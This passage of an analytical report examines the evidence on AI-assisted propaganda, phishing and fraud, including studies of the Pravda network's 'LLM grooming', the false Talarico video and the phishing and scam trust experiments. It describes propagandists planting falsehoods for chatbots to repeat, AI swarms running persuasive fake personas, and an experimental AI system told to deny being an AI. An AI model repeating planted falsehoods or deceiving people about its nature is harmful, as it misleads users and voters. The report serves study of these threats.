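| French agency's invented news sites, six continents | Anthropic, September 2026 | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, little engagement | 2 |
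| About 1,000 fake accounts, Malaysia | Anthropic, September 2026 | No sign that real communities picked the content up | 2 |

How much an operation published had little to do with how many people it reached. The French agency's network published thousands of articles and stayed in category 2, while the operator in the Central African Republic could use a station that already had listeners. Anthropic likewise found that, across its cases, content reached the most real people when state media distributed it.

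An operation can also reach a high category without AI doing the persuading. The Russian operation was rated 5 partly because of a trick in Peru, where the operators said they had impersonated an education authority and got schools to organise events about Ukraine. The events featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. At least one event took place. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring people who support Bandera from entering Poland. The operation used ChatGPT mainly to write its internal reports, and AI-made fakes were a minority of the work.

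The model probably made more difference in the Iranian case. Linvill told NPR that it helped the operators write text authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which a similar operation would have struggled to do a few years ago.

The scale measures how far content spreads, not whether it persuades people. In Bolivia the Russian group circulated a fake recording of a water company employee claiming that the government was about to cut off La Paz's water. The government denied this, so officials evidently thought the recording was worth answering, but the denial doesn't show how many residents believed it.

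Operators' own figures are also weak evidence. The Russian operators took credit in their reports for events they had nothing to do with. The Malaysian platform's dashboard showed millions of views and likes for one official's account, but Anthropic could not verify them, and the platform's purpose was to generate fake views and likes.

The companies' disclosures probably leave out some successful operations. A company sees only what people do with its own models, and may be unable to track the content once it is online. Anthropic says that its published cases are the most notable ones rather than typical misuse. But it stopped several operations before they could build an audience, which partly explains their low reach. Some operators come back. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that the company had exposed a year earlier, and which was now also using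 other companies' tools to make videos. STORM-2035, an operation with likely links to Iran, also returned after a ban. OpenAI (2025) found it writing comments in batches of about a dozen for accounts that posed as local residents.

Google's threat researchers reported in January 2025 that propagandists had used its Gemini models for research, translation, creating personas and finding ways to reach more people. Iranian groups accounted for about three quarters of this use. Google found that the models made propagandists more productive, but it saw no breakthrough capabilities.

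The most ambitious plans on record come from GoLaxy, a Chinese company with ties to the state. In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University published findings from a large set of its internal documents. According to them, GoLaxy had built a system to profile people from their social media activity and write messages tailored to them. They also said it had worked on campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan and had collected data on at least 117 members of the US Congress. GoLaxy denied running a bot network or profiling people psychologically. The documents are good evidence of what the company wanted to do but little evidence that it worked. A contractor has reason to exaggerate how well its product works, and collecting data on politicians doesn't show that voters changed their minds.

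GoLaxy may have more competitors in future. The head of investigations at Alethea, a firm that detects disinformation, told Axios that AI has lowered the cost of entry enough for many more companies to sell such services (*Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, 2025).

### The American midterms of 2026

The US midterm elections of November 3, 2026 were the latest large test. In October, Drozdiak (2026), in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, reported that people familiar with US intelligence had warned that foreign campaigns were already targeting voters. Russia was the most aggressive and tried to discredit lawmakers who had supported Ukraine. China focused on races that mattered for American policy towards it, while Iran tried to undermine faith in the electoral system as a whole. It was less clear whether anyone had run the kind of large, AI-planned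 campaign against the midterms that companies had exposed abroad.

#### Advertisements made with AI

American campaigns and their supporters have visibly spent far more on AI-made content. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found 33 advertisements made or altered with AI by May 2026. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reports 164 by early September, with just under $80 million spent on showing them. Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reports that the count reached 220 in October, with spending of at least $137 million. The Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) gives the same spending total.

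Nine days after the vote, Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, put final spending at more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure and reported that 90% of the advertisements came from Republican-affiliated groups. These figures imply that spending in 2024 was at most about $62,000, which is why the multiple is so large.

Some of these advertisements showed things that never happened. A group called Citizens for Sanity posted six that mocked James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. PolitiFact describes a lifelike Talarico proclaiming that "Jesus Christ was a radical feminist" at an event that did not take place.

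In the September count, 69% of the advertisements carried no notice that AI had helped make them. By October the share was above 70%, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). The true share is probably higher, because the Wesleyan researchers found some of the advertisements by searching for such notices and could easily miss those with neither a notice nor obvious AI images. The count also provides little evidence about the use of language models, since a viewer may notice a synthetic face but cannot tell who wrote the script.

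Spending also doesn't measure how many votes the advertisements changed. By October, sponsors had spent an average of about $620,000 to show each one. AI can make an advertisement cheaper to produce, but a campaign still has to buy the airtime. Ordinary advertisements barely changed votes in the experiments from the 2016 campaign, and the counts are no evidence that the AI-made ones did better.

Measuring the effect of the foreign campaigns is harder still. Drozdiak notes that an operation may aim to change opinion on a broad subject such as support for Ukraine, rather than the result of one race. An official assessment is also less likely than after earlier elections, because the Trump administration has dismantled the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and the intelligence centre that dealt with foreign influence. It argued that these bodies were curtailing free speech.

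#### The false Talarico video

Talarico was also the target of a Russian operation. On October 20, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused him of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that more than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account behind it. The network analysis company Graphika and other researchers connected the video to Storm-1516, a group linked to Russia that had spread a similar false accusation in 2024 against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president.

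The next morning, NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, asked three widely used AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation without identifying it as fake. So did AI Overview, the summary above Google's search results, though the sources it cited did not mention the accusation. Google and Microsoft had both announced election safeguards in September.

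The 850,000 views are documented, although a view may last only a few seconds. NewsGuard's test shows how the chatbots would answer, but not how many voters asked them or believed the answers. The quiz experiments give some reason for concern, because people often followed a chatbot's wrong answers to questions they could not check themselves.

### Can propagandists plant falsehoods in chatbots?

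Some propagandists appear to write for chatbots rather than for people. The main suspect is a group of pro-Russian sites, known as the Pravda network or Portal Kombat, that republishes enormous numbers of articles but attracts few human readers. Its suspected aim, which researchers call "LLM grooming", is to get its claims into the material that models learn from or find when they search the web. Recorded Future's *Russian Influence Assets Converge on Moldovan Elections* (2025) describes the network's Moldovan branch, which was active before the country's parliamentary election.

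Estimates of how well this works vary widely. In early 2025, NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories from the Pravda network, and they repeated the falsehoods in about a third of their answers. In July 2026, the British think tank Demos published research by CASM Technology, a laboratory that studies the reliability of online information. CASM concluded that Russian actors were deliberately targeting chatbots. Drozdiak reports that the chatbots cited falsehoods from a propaganda group as legitimate in nearly 500 of 3,000 queries, about one in six.

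Alyukov and colleagues found much less in a 2025 study for the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. Only 5% of the answers they collected from four chatbots repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, usually with a warning that the claims were disputed or unverified. They concluded that the cause was mostly "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published so little that a chatbot's search finds hardly anything but the propaganda.

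Much of the disagreement probably comes from the questions asked. NewsGuard started from falsehoods that the network was known to promote, and some of its questions took the falsehood for granted or asked the chatbot to write something based on it. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but it overstates how often someone with an ordinary question would encounter the propaganda. None of these percentages is an estimate of the share of all chatbot answers that contain Russian falsehoods, which must be far smaller.

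If the network had corrupted what models learn in training, chatbots should repeat its claims even on subjects that reliable sources cover well, whereas if data voids are to blame, they should do so mainly on obscure or very recent subjects. The Talarico case fits the data-void explanation. The video was less than a day old, so the chatbots could hardly have learned about it in training and must have found it on the web. The Council on Foreign Relations adds that Storm-1516 may not have been targeting chatbots and may have benefited by accident.

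A propagandist can exploit data voids without access to a model's training, but the advantage usually ends once journalists publish rebuttals that a chatbot can find. It may last on subjects that no reliable outlet covers. Drozdiak notes that many mainstream publishers, for copyright reasons, block AI companies from collecting their articles. This leaves less competition for propaganda sites, which welcome the collection.

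### Does a larger supply of propaganda matter?

Researchers agree that propagandists can now produce far more material, but disagree about how much difference it makes. The most prominent warning is *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* by Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, published in *Science* in January 2026. They define a swarm as a group of AI-controlled accounts that keep lasting identities and memories, coordinate towards a shared goal and adjust to how people respond, with little human supervision. Older networks of fake accounts repeated the same text, but a swarm could join a community, take part in its everyday conversations and gradually create the impression that many independent people share an opinion. People judge what is normal or reasonable partly by what others seem to think, so this false consensus could influence them even if no single message is very persuasive.

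*Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews in Taiwan and India. People who work against propaganda in Taiwan saw deception as only one part of a wider effort to make certain views look more or less common online than they are. In India, people who made political content with AI wanted to persuade rather than deceive, and they often left their use of AI obvious, partly to reduce their legal risks. In both places, AI was useful mainly for saving effort, working across languages and formats, and avoiding detection.

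Simon, Altay and Mercier had argued the opposite in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023). The internet was full of misinformation long before language models, yet most people see little of it, because a small group with strong views and low trust in institutions consumes most of it. They argued that misinformation is limited by a shortage of readers, so most of the additional text will go unread. They also expected better quality to add little, since people who want to believe a false story seldom need it to be well made.

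Kapoor and Narayanan tested this view against the 2024 elections. They reviewed 78 uses of AI collected by the magazine *WIRED* and found that half involved no intent to deceive. For the deceptive half, they estimated that someone could have made similar content without AI for a few hundred dollars at most, by hiring an editor or a voice actor. If they are right, the cost of making such content was not a barrier even without AI.

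In the swarm scenario, the argument about demand may not hold, because a swarm goes where people are already talking and doesn't have to wait for readers to seek out its articles. It falsifies the number of people on each side, which readers can absorb without following a link. Even if a single fake is cheap to make without AI, keeping a thousand believable characters in conversation for months would take a large staff. The 2024 elections also came before most of the AI agents that could run a swarm.

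The sceptics can answer that fake accounts need an audience too. The Malaysian platform ran about a thousand accounts and the French agency's network more than 250, and neither got beyond category 2. Defenders of the swarm theory might object that these are only the networks investigators caught. The 2025 operation for hire is the closest thing to a working swarm on record, and it supports both sides a little. Anthropic reported that its personas had engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, but that none of its content went viral. Virality is a poor measure of the operation's success, because the operators seem to have preferred long-term contact to viral posts. Nobody surveyed the people the personas engaged with.

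The demand argument describes most of the disclosed operations well, including the French agency's thousands of ignored articles. It works less well where better material also gets wider distribution. Fluent English helped the Iranian operators get their articles accepted by editors, even if few readers responded. The argument also assumes that a falsehood competes with plenty of other material for attention, which is not the case in a data void. When someone asks a chatbot about an accusation that is a few hours old, the demand already exists and there may be nothing else to read, so even a small amount of false material can determine the answer.

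## How well does phishing written by language models work?

In the largest experiment so far on tailored phishing, 10% of recipients clicked the link in an email that language models had written for them personally. About 4% clicked the link in a generic email, and 24% clicked the link in one tailored by hand. Published click rates range from under 4% to over 50%. Much of that variation seems to come from who received the emails and what the emails offered, rather than from whether a person or a model wrote them.

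### A field experiment with 7,741 university employees

In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026), Czybik, Kouam and colleagues sent phishing emails to 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany, which regularly tests its staff this way. They found public information on the web about 4,010 of the employees. For most of these people, small open language models summarized the information in a short profile and used it to write a tailored email, usually about an academic matter such as a conference or a collaboration.

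A senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote tailored emails by hand to another 100 people, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each. The remaining employees got one of two generic emails. One was a human-written password-reset message adapted from the university's earlier exercises, and the other was a survey invitation written by GPT-4o.

| Email | Reached inboxes | Clicks | Click rate |
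|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by hand | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by a model | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Tailored by models | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% |
| Tailored by hand | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

The 10.0% rate is a share of all 3,310 emails sent, while the other rates are shares of only the emails that arrived. As a share of emails that arrived, it would be 10.4%.

There was no detectable difference between generic emails written by a person and those written by a model. Tailored emails did much better when a person wrote them. With only 99 recipients, the true rate for hand-tailored emails could be from about 17% to 34%, but even 17% is well above the models' result.

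Czybik and colleagues describe the hand-tailored emails as an upper bound on what better models could achieve. That is hard to justify, because the emails reflect seven minutes of one person's work, and more time or skill could produce better ones. The models were also weak by current standards, since they dated from late 2024 and early 2025 and the researchers chose ones small enough to run on a single graphics processor. In a small trial with volunteers, ChatGPT produced better profiles than these models.

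Real attacks might get more clicks or fewer. The staff had received training and knew a phishing exercise was coming, which probably made them more careful. But the university let the emails past its spam filter, so the click rates apply only to phishing that reaches the inbox.

### Is the gain 2.74 times, 2.4 times or 1.8 times?

Czybik and colleagues report that tailoring raised the click rate 2.74 times. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a press release from the Berlin institute where two of the researchers work, gives 2.4. The choice of generic email explains only part of the difference. The higher figure combines both generic emails, but it also combines both kinds of tailored email, including those written by hand:

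(330 + 24) / (3,177 + 99) ≈ 10.8%

(79 + 65) / (1,918 + 1,735) ≈ 3.9%

10.8% / 3.9% ≈ 2.74

Only 3% of the tailored emails were tailored by hand, but these got so many clicks that leaving them out lowers the ratio to 2.6. BIFOLD did not specify which generic email it used for its own figure, but it was probably the hand-written one, since dividing 10.0% by that email's 4.1% gives 2.4. The paper also uses 2.4 for the lead of hand-tailored emails over model-tailored ones, which is a separate comparison.

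Neither figure is the fairest estimate, because everyone who got a tailored email had public information online, while 85% of the generic emails delivered went to people who had none. People with public information were more likely to click on a generic email (5.9%, compared with 3.6% of people without it).

For comparison, Czybik and colleagues sent generic emails to 600 people, chosen at random from those with publicly available information. Of these emails, 547 arrived and 32 got a click. People who received emails tailored by a language model were 1.8 times as likely to click as people who received generic ones, a gain of 4.5 percentage points. Because the generic emails got so few clicks, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.5.

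Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of personal details, because the emails also differed in subject. The generic ones were about a password and a survey, and the tailored ones were mostly invitations. The experiment didn't include a generic conference invitation, which would have been a better comparison.

#### More information did not help

The researchers also divided people by the length of the profile that the models had written about them. Tailoring roughly doubled the click rate for people with short and medium profiles, but made little or no difference for those with long ones:

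| Length of profile | Tailored by models | Generic |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 12.7% (136 of 1,073) | 5.5% (10 of 183) |
| Medium | 12.1% (128 of 1,062) | 6.6% (12 of 181) |
| Long | 6.3% (66 of 1,042) | 5.5% (10 of 183) |

Czybik and colleagues suggest that the models paraphrased long profiles and used fewer of the concrete facts that make an email convincing. Their measurements support this only weakly, because the typical email reused 17% of the words in a long profile and 18% of those in a shorter one, a tiny difference compared with the halving of the click rate.

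Another possibility is that people with long profiles, such as professors, get so many unsolicited invitations that they ignore them. This would explain why they clicked on fewer tailored emails than other people did, but on about as many generic ones.

### Why did another experiment find 54%?

In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) tested emails on 101 volunteers. The click rate was 12% for a reworked spam email, 54% for both emails by human experts and emails by a fully automated AI system, and 56% when a person checked the AI system's work.

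These percentages represent 3 clicks from 26 people, 13 from 24, 14 from 26 and 14 from 25. The true rate for the automated emails could therefore be anywhere from about 35% to 71%. Even 35% is far above the 10% in Braunschweig, so chance alone doesn't explain the gap.

The volunteers had much more reason to click than the staff in Braunschweig. They had signed up through flyers and university mailing lists, in return for a $5 gift card or donation, and had told the researchers their field and where they studied or worked. They expected targeted marketing emails based on this information. The emails offered research opportunities, which many of them probably wanted. One participant said they were already applying for similar programmes. The university in Braunschweig had told its staff to watch for phishing and delete anything suspicious.

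The AI system also used a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best of 2024. The system's research on the volunteers was accurate and sufficient in 88% of cases, helped by information they gave when they signed up.

Most of the rise from 12% to 54% seems to come from comparing a poor phishing email with a good one, rather than from tailoring. The 12% came from a spam message that the researchers had taken from their own inboxes and toned down until email programs accepted it. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), the human experts wrote a single email for their whole group, inviting students from all fields to work as research assistants. It got as many clicks as emails that the AI had researched for each person.

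The tie between AI and the human experts is also uncertain, because a formatting error changed how the link appeared in 11 of the 24 human-written emails. Of those 11 recipients, 8 clicked, compared with 5 of the other 13 (38%). The AI may therefore have been better than the experts, but the groups are far too small to establish that. Only 60 of the 101 volunteers clicked or claimed their gift card within a week. If some of the others never checked their email, the click rates among people who saw the messages were higher than reported.

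The two experiments made different comparisons, which may be why their results seem to conflict on whether people still write better phishing emails than models. The Braunschweig experiment compared small models with a person who tailored every email. Heiding and colleagues compared a leading model with people who wrote one email for all recipients. Neither experiment compared a leading model with a person who tailored each email.

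### How 14 clicks became a statistic about AI phishing

Many people know the 54% as a Microsoft figure. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* of October 2025 contrasts 54% for "AI-automated phishing emails" with 12% for "standard attempts", and a Microsoft summary repeats the 54% and calls it a 4.5-fold increase. PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often* quotes the 54% from the report.

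The figure almost certainly comes from Heiding and colleagues and not from Microsoft's own observations of real attacks. Microsoft (2025) lists the 2024 version of their paper among its references. Both percentages match, and 54 divided by 12 is 4.5. The statistic is thus based on 14 clicks by 26 volunteers, compared with 3 clicks by another 26, although it sounds like a measurement of phishing in general.

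PC Gamer's headline also wrongly presents the comparison as AI versus human phishing. The human experts in the experiment achieved 54% too.

The same group of researchers reported several other high figures. *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024) describes an earlier experiment with 112 people, in which emails by GPT-4 got click rates of up to 44%. Emails that people wrote using psychological techniques reached 79%, and emails that combined the two methods got between 43% and 81%. Heiding, Schneier and Vishwanath (2024) state in *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* that 60% of participants fell for AI-automated phishing. These rates help compare emails within one experiment, but they poorly predict how many employees of an ordinary company would click.

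### The pretext matters more than the author

Larger experiments with generic emails give a better idea of what changes when a model does the writing. Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, tested 9,129 employees of a large American university. In lateral phishing, the attacker writes from a colleague's hijacked account, so the message comes from inside the organisation. GPT-4 and a communications professional each wrote emails for three situations:

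| Pretext | Clicked: human / GPT-4 | Entered data: human / GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Request from the recipient's supervisor | 21.7% / 21.3% | 10.6% / 11.1% |
| Glasses for an upcoming solar eclipse | 6.7% / 10.3% | 2.5% / 4.2% |
| Job offer from an unknown colleague | 4.5% / 4.8% | 1.2% / 0.9% |
| All emails | 10.9% / 12.2% | 4.8% / 5.4% |

GPT-4 did clearly better with the eclipse email, but its small overall lead could be due to chance. The pretext mattered far more than who wrote the email. A message that seemed to come from a supervisor got more than four times as many clicks as a job offer, whoever wrote it.

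The test may understate the difference between GPT-4 and the human, because the researchers edited the human's emails to match GPT-4's in urgency, subject and degree of personalisation. This made the comparison of writing fairer, but removed any advantage either might have gained by choosing a better approach.

Recipients' survey answers also suggest that the apparent sender matters most. Bethany and colleagues asked people who had entered data how much several reasons had influenced them, on a scale from 1 to 5. The internal email address averaged 4.77, the relevance of the message 4.35 and urgency 3.43. These numbers are rough because only 34 of 463 people answered. They still suggest that tailoring might help in phishing, even though it adds little to political arguments, because a personal detail can make a stranger's message look genuine.

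Weinz and colleagues (2025) ran an even larger study, with 36,699 people at three organisations. According to a summary by Czybik and colleagues, click rates on model-written emails exceeded 30% in some cases, particularly at smaller companies, and these emails sometimes did better than traditional phishing. The emails were fixed texts that weren't tailored to individuals, so the study is further evidence that phishing can achieve high click rates without tailoring.

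Hoxhunt, a company that sells phishing training, has published comparisons between AI and its own human specialists. By its figures, AI was 31% less effective than the humans in 2023, 10% less effective in November 2024 and 24% more effective in March 2025. The trend is plausible because models improved greatly over that period, but Hoxhunt has a commercial interest in the threat appearing serious. The 24% is also a relative increase. If 4% of people click on the human-written emails, about 5% click on the AI-written ones.

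Some experiments measure how convincing a message looks instead of whether anyone clicks. In a pilot at Brigham Young University, 25 people ranked text messages that GPT-4 and human writers had tailored to them. Journalists drew stronger conclusions from it than a ranking by 25 people can support. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) likewise measured how suspicious people found AI-written emails, because sending them to real targets raises ethical concerns. People asked to judge a message are probably more alert than people hurrying through their inbox.

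### What happens after the click?

A click doesn't show that the recipient gave away a password or lost money. In the study by Bethany and colleagues, 44% of the people who clicked entered data. The share was about half for the supervisor's request but less than a quarter for the job offer, so two emails with the same click rate could do different amounts of damage.

The click rate also depends on which recipients are counted. About half of the recipients in that study opened the email, so the click rate was 11.5% among all recipients but 23% among those who opened it.

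It is much less certain how often a click leads to a theft. Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate, so they used marketing figures, in which between 0.6% and 7.9% of clicks lead to a sale, depending on the industry. Bethany and colleagues cite a study of real phishing campaigns in which at least 7.42% of visitors to the phishing sites gave up their login details and later suffered fraudulent transactions. This is close to the top of the range that Heiding and colleagues assumed, but the study covered phishing from before language models were in common use.

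### What tailoring costs

Czybik and colleagues spent $20 on web searches and estimate that renting a graphics processor for about 50 hours would cost another $100. The total comes to 3 cents for each of the 4,010 emails. If 10% of recipients click, each click costs about 30 cents.

The paper's introduction gives a different total of $150 for sending tailored emails to 3,310 people. At 3 cents each, those emails would cost only $99. The higher total may include the cost of sending them, but the paper doesn't itemise it or explain the difference. At $150 for 330 clicks, each click cost 45 cents. The itemised costs leave out the time needed to build the system and the researchers' manual check of every email.

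Tailoring emails by hand costs much more than using a model. Tailoring 100 emails by hand took 11 hours and 40 minutes and produced 24 clicks, or about 29 minutes of work per click. That is about $17 a click at the average American wage used by Heiding and colleagues, $34.55 an hour, and about $1.10 at their global average of $2.25 an hour. Each click therefore costs nearly four times as much by hand as with a model at the global average wage, and more than 50 times as much at the American one. But the models get fewer clicks from the same number of people, so someone with only a few valuable targets might still prefer to do the work by hand.

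A generic email, which costs almost nothing to write, is the more relevant comparison for a mass mailing. Among people about whom public information was available, tailoring produced 4.5 more clicks per 100 emails. At $3 per 100 emails, each extra click costs about 66 cents.

Whether that pays depends on what a click is worth. Heiding and colleagues assume that a successful theft brings in $136, a figure from industry. The expected revenue from one email is then

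revenue = $136 × click rate × share of clicks that lead to a theft

Tailoring would cost 3 cents per email. The extra clicks would bring in about 14 cents per email at the median rate from marketing, 2.35%, but only about 4 cents at the lowest rate, 0.6%, which barely covers the cost.

Heiding and colleagues conclude that AI can make phishing up to 50 times as profitable in large campaigns. That estimate depends on the 54% click rate among their volunteers. They estimate that building an automated system costs about $16,000, for 260 hours of work, and that at the 2.35% rate an attacker would recover this after emailing about 9,900 people. If only 10% of recipients clicked, as in Braunschweig, the attacker would have to email about 70,000. Better coding tools have probably made such a system cheaper to build since then, so an attacker would need to email fewer people in either case.

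The calculation changes for an attacker who needs only one employee to click in order to get into an organisation's network. If people decide independently of each other, the number of emails needed for a 90% chance of at least one click is

*n* = ln(0.1) / ln(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the click rate. With the rates from Braunschweig for people with public information, this gives about 21 emails tailored by models or 39 generic ones. Tailoring could thus make a real difference against an office of 20 people, but against a university with thousands of employees, even a generic email is almost certain to get a click if it gets past the filters.

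## Has AI made real fraud worse?

Fraudsters now use language models in their daily work, and reported fraud losses are rising in the United States and Britain, but nobody has shown how much of the rise AI has caused. The clearest evidence of AI's effect comes from people who worked inside scam operations. National loss figures are much weaker evidence, though news reports often link them to AI.

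### Inside the scam compounds

In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger befriends or courts someone by text message for weeks, then steers them into a fake investment, usually in cryptocurrency. Crime syndicates run many of these scams from compounds in Southeast Asia, where trafficked people do much of the typing. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed five victims and 145 insiders. Most of the insiders were low-level scammers who had survived trafficking, but 30 were more senior, including team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

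The workers first message large numbers of people, often pretending to have the wrong number, and drop anyone who seems poor or suspicious. They spend weeks or months building trust with the rest, writing every day as an invented character and following a script. Once a victim trusts the character, a senior specialist takes over and extracts the money. In one operation in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on the first two stages. Nearly all of that work is scripted text, the kind of work a language model could most easily take over.

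So far, models mostly help the workers rather than replace them. Gressel and colleagues began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 insiders they interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. Workers used it to polish drafts, translate messages into languages such as Arabic and Portuguese, and suggest replies to conversations they pasted in. A minority described trials in which one worker used a model to chat with several victims at once. The sample was not random, because the researchers found the insiders through aid groups and personal contacts.

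No insider reported a scam that AI ran from start to finish. The main obstacle was that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for a model by the message. That could change as models get cheaper or as police raid more compounds. The syndicates would probably still leave the final stage to people, since a mistake there can waste weeks of work.

### A seven-day test of trust

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a model could build trust on its own. Twenty-two volunteers, mostly from a university community, texted with two partners on WhatsApp for seven days. They thought both partners were human and had to spend at least 15 minutes a day on each.

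One partner was a university employee with six hours of training in scammers' methods, and the other was a system based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The system made small typing errors, waited before replying, went offline at night and revived conversations that had gone quiet. One sentence of instructions was enough to make it deny being an AI. Both kept the conversations friendly rather than romantic.

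Afterwards, the volunteers reported more trust in the AI on standard questionnaires (*p* = 0.007). If people trusted both partners equally, a gap at least that large would appear by chance in about 7 of 1,000 such experiments. The gap was clearest for emotional trust and smaller for reliability, where it could have been due to chance. The volunteers also sent the AI between 70% and 80% of their messages.

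On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18% (about four).

With so few people, this difference may be due to chance. Every volunteer received both requests, so the comparison depends on those who agreed to only one. If all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, six agreed only to the AI's request and nobody agreed only to the human's. A split that uneven would happen by chance about 3% of the time. If even one of the four turned the AI down, the probability rises to 7% or more.

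The AI also recommended a productivity app while the human partners recommended a puzzle app, so some volunteers may have preferred the AI's app. The human partners took part as one of their duties at work. Unlike real scammers, they didn't have months of practice and weren't acting under threat. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than handing over savings.

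When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues put this down to hindsight, and the volunteers could apparently spot the signs once they had a reason to look. A few volunteers had become suspicious during the week but accepted the AI's excuses.

The experiment makes it plausible that a model could do the work of the 87%. It doesn't show whether victims would then lose more money, because the human partners in the experiment were probably worse at the job than the people a model would replace.

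### What the official figures show

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports from the American public. It received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, up from 859,532 in 2024, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. Fraud accounted for about $17.7 billion of the almost $21 billion lost. Total losses grew by 26%, according to AARP, an organisation for older Americans. IC3 reports that victims lost $8.6 billion to investment scams, $929 million to romance scams and $3 billion to business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a boss, colleague or supplier to redirect a payment.

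The FBI also counted AI-related complaints for the first time. PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* reports that 22,364 complaints "contained references to" AI, with losses of $893 million. That is about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses.

The average loss in these complaints was about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, investment scams accounted for $632 million, or 71%, of the AI-related losses, but only 41% of losses overall. Investment scams tend to cause large losses whether or not the scammer uses AI, so the higher average doesn't mean that AI doubles what a scam brings in.

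Britain has a longer series on the kind of fraud that depends most on persuasion. In authorised payment fraud, the victim is tricked into sending the money themselves, whereas in unauthorised fraud the criminal takes it, for example with stolen card details. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the trade body for British banks, gives these losses:

| Year | All authorised payment fraud | Investment scams | Romance scams |
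|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £420.7m | £109.4m | £17.8m |
| 2021 | £583.2m | £171.7m | £30.9m |
| 2022 | £485.2m | £114.1m | £31.3m |
| 2023 | £459.7m | £107.8m | £36.5m |
| 2024 | £484.0m | £158.1m | £31.8m |
| 2025 | £576.4m | £221.5m | £39.2m |

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and total losses fell the following year. They rose by 19% in 2025 but remained below the 2021 peak. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) puts authorised fraud at £316 million in the first half of 2026, up 22% on a year earlier. If the second half is similar, 2026 will set a record.

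The total combines opposite trends. In investment, romance, purchase and advance fee scams, the victim believes a false story and means to pay the criminal. Losses from each of these reached a record in 2025. In a second kind of scam, the criminal diverts a payment meant for someone else, by sending a false invoice or posing as a chief executive, a bank or the police. Losses from this kind fell to their lowest since at least 2021. The email to the bookkeeper in the first section is an example of it, and one might have expected fluent AI-written emails to make it more common.

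That decline doesn't prove AI is useless for impersonation. Banks now check whether the name on an account matches the intended recipient, which can stop a diverted payment but not an investment the victim believes in, so criminals may have sent more and better emails and still earned less from them. Email was also the starting point for only 1% of authorised fraud cases in 2025 and 7% of losses, so click rates in phishing experiments are a poor guide to most of this fraud.

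Other British data suggest a different trend. Muncaster (2026) reports in *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* that organisations filed more than 220,000 cases with the National Fraud Database in the first half of 2026, a record for that half of the year, with identity fraud and account takeovers driving the rise. In the same months, UK Finance's count of unauthorised fraud fell by 17%. The two series count different things, so quoting only one can make fraud appear to be rising or falling.

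### Why the figures cannot isolate AI

Most victims never report their losses, and those who do often cannot know whether the scammer used AI. They may later suspect a cloned voice or a fake celebrity video, but a message that a scammer polished with ChatGPT just looks well written. iTnews reports that the FBI accepts its figures for AI-related fraud may be too low.

They could also be too high in places. IC3 treats "AI Related" as a descriptor, an extra label it can add only to a complaint that already has a crime type. The label may mean that the scammer used AI, that the victim suspected it, or perhaps that the scammer was selling shares in a fake AI company. Some news reports don't distinguish between these cases. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* describes the $893 million as losses to "AI-enabled fraud". IC3's label also covers fake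 voices and videos, so it cannot measure the effect of language models alone.

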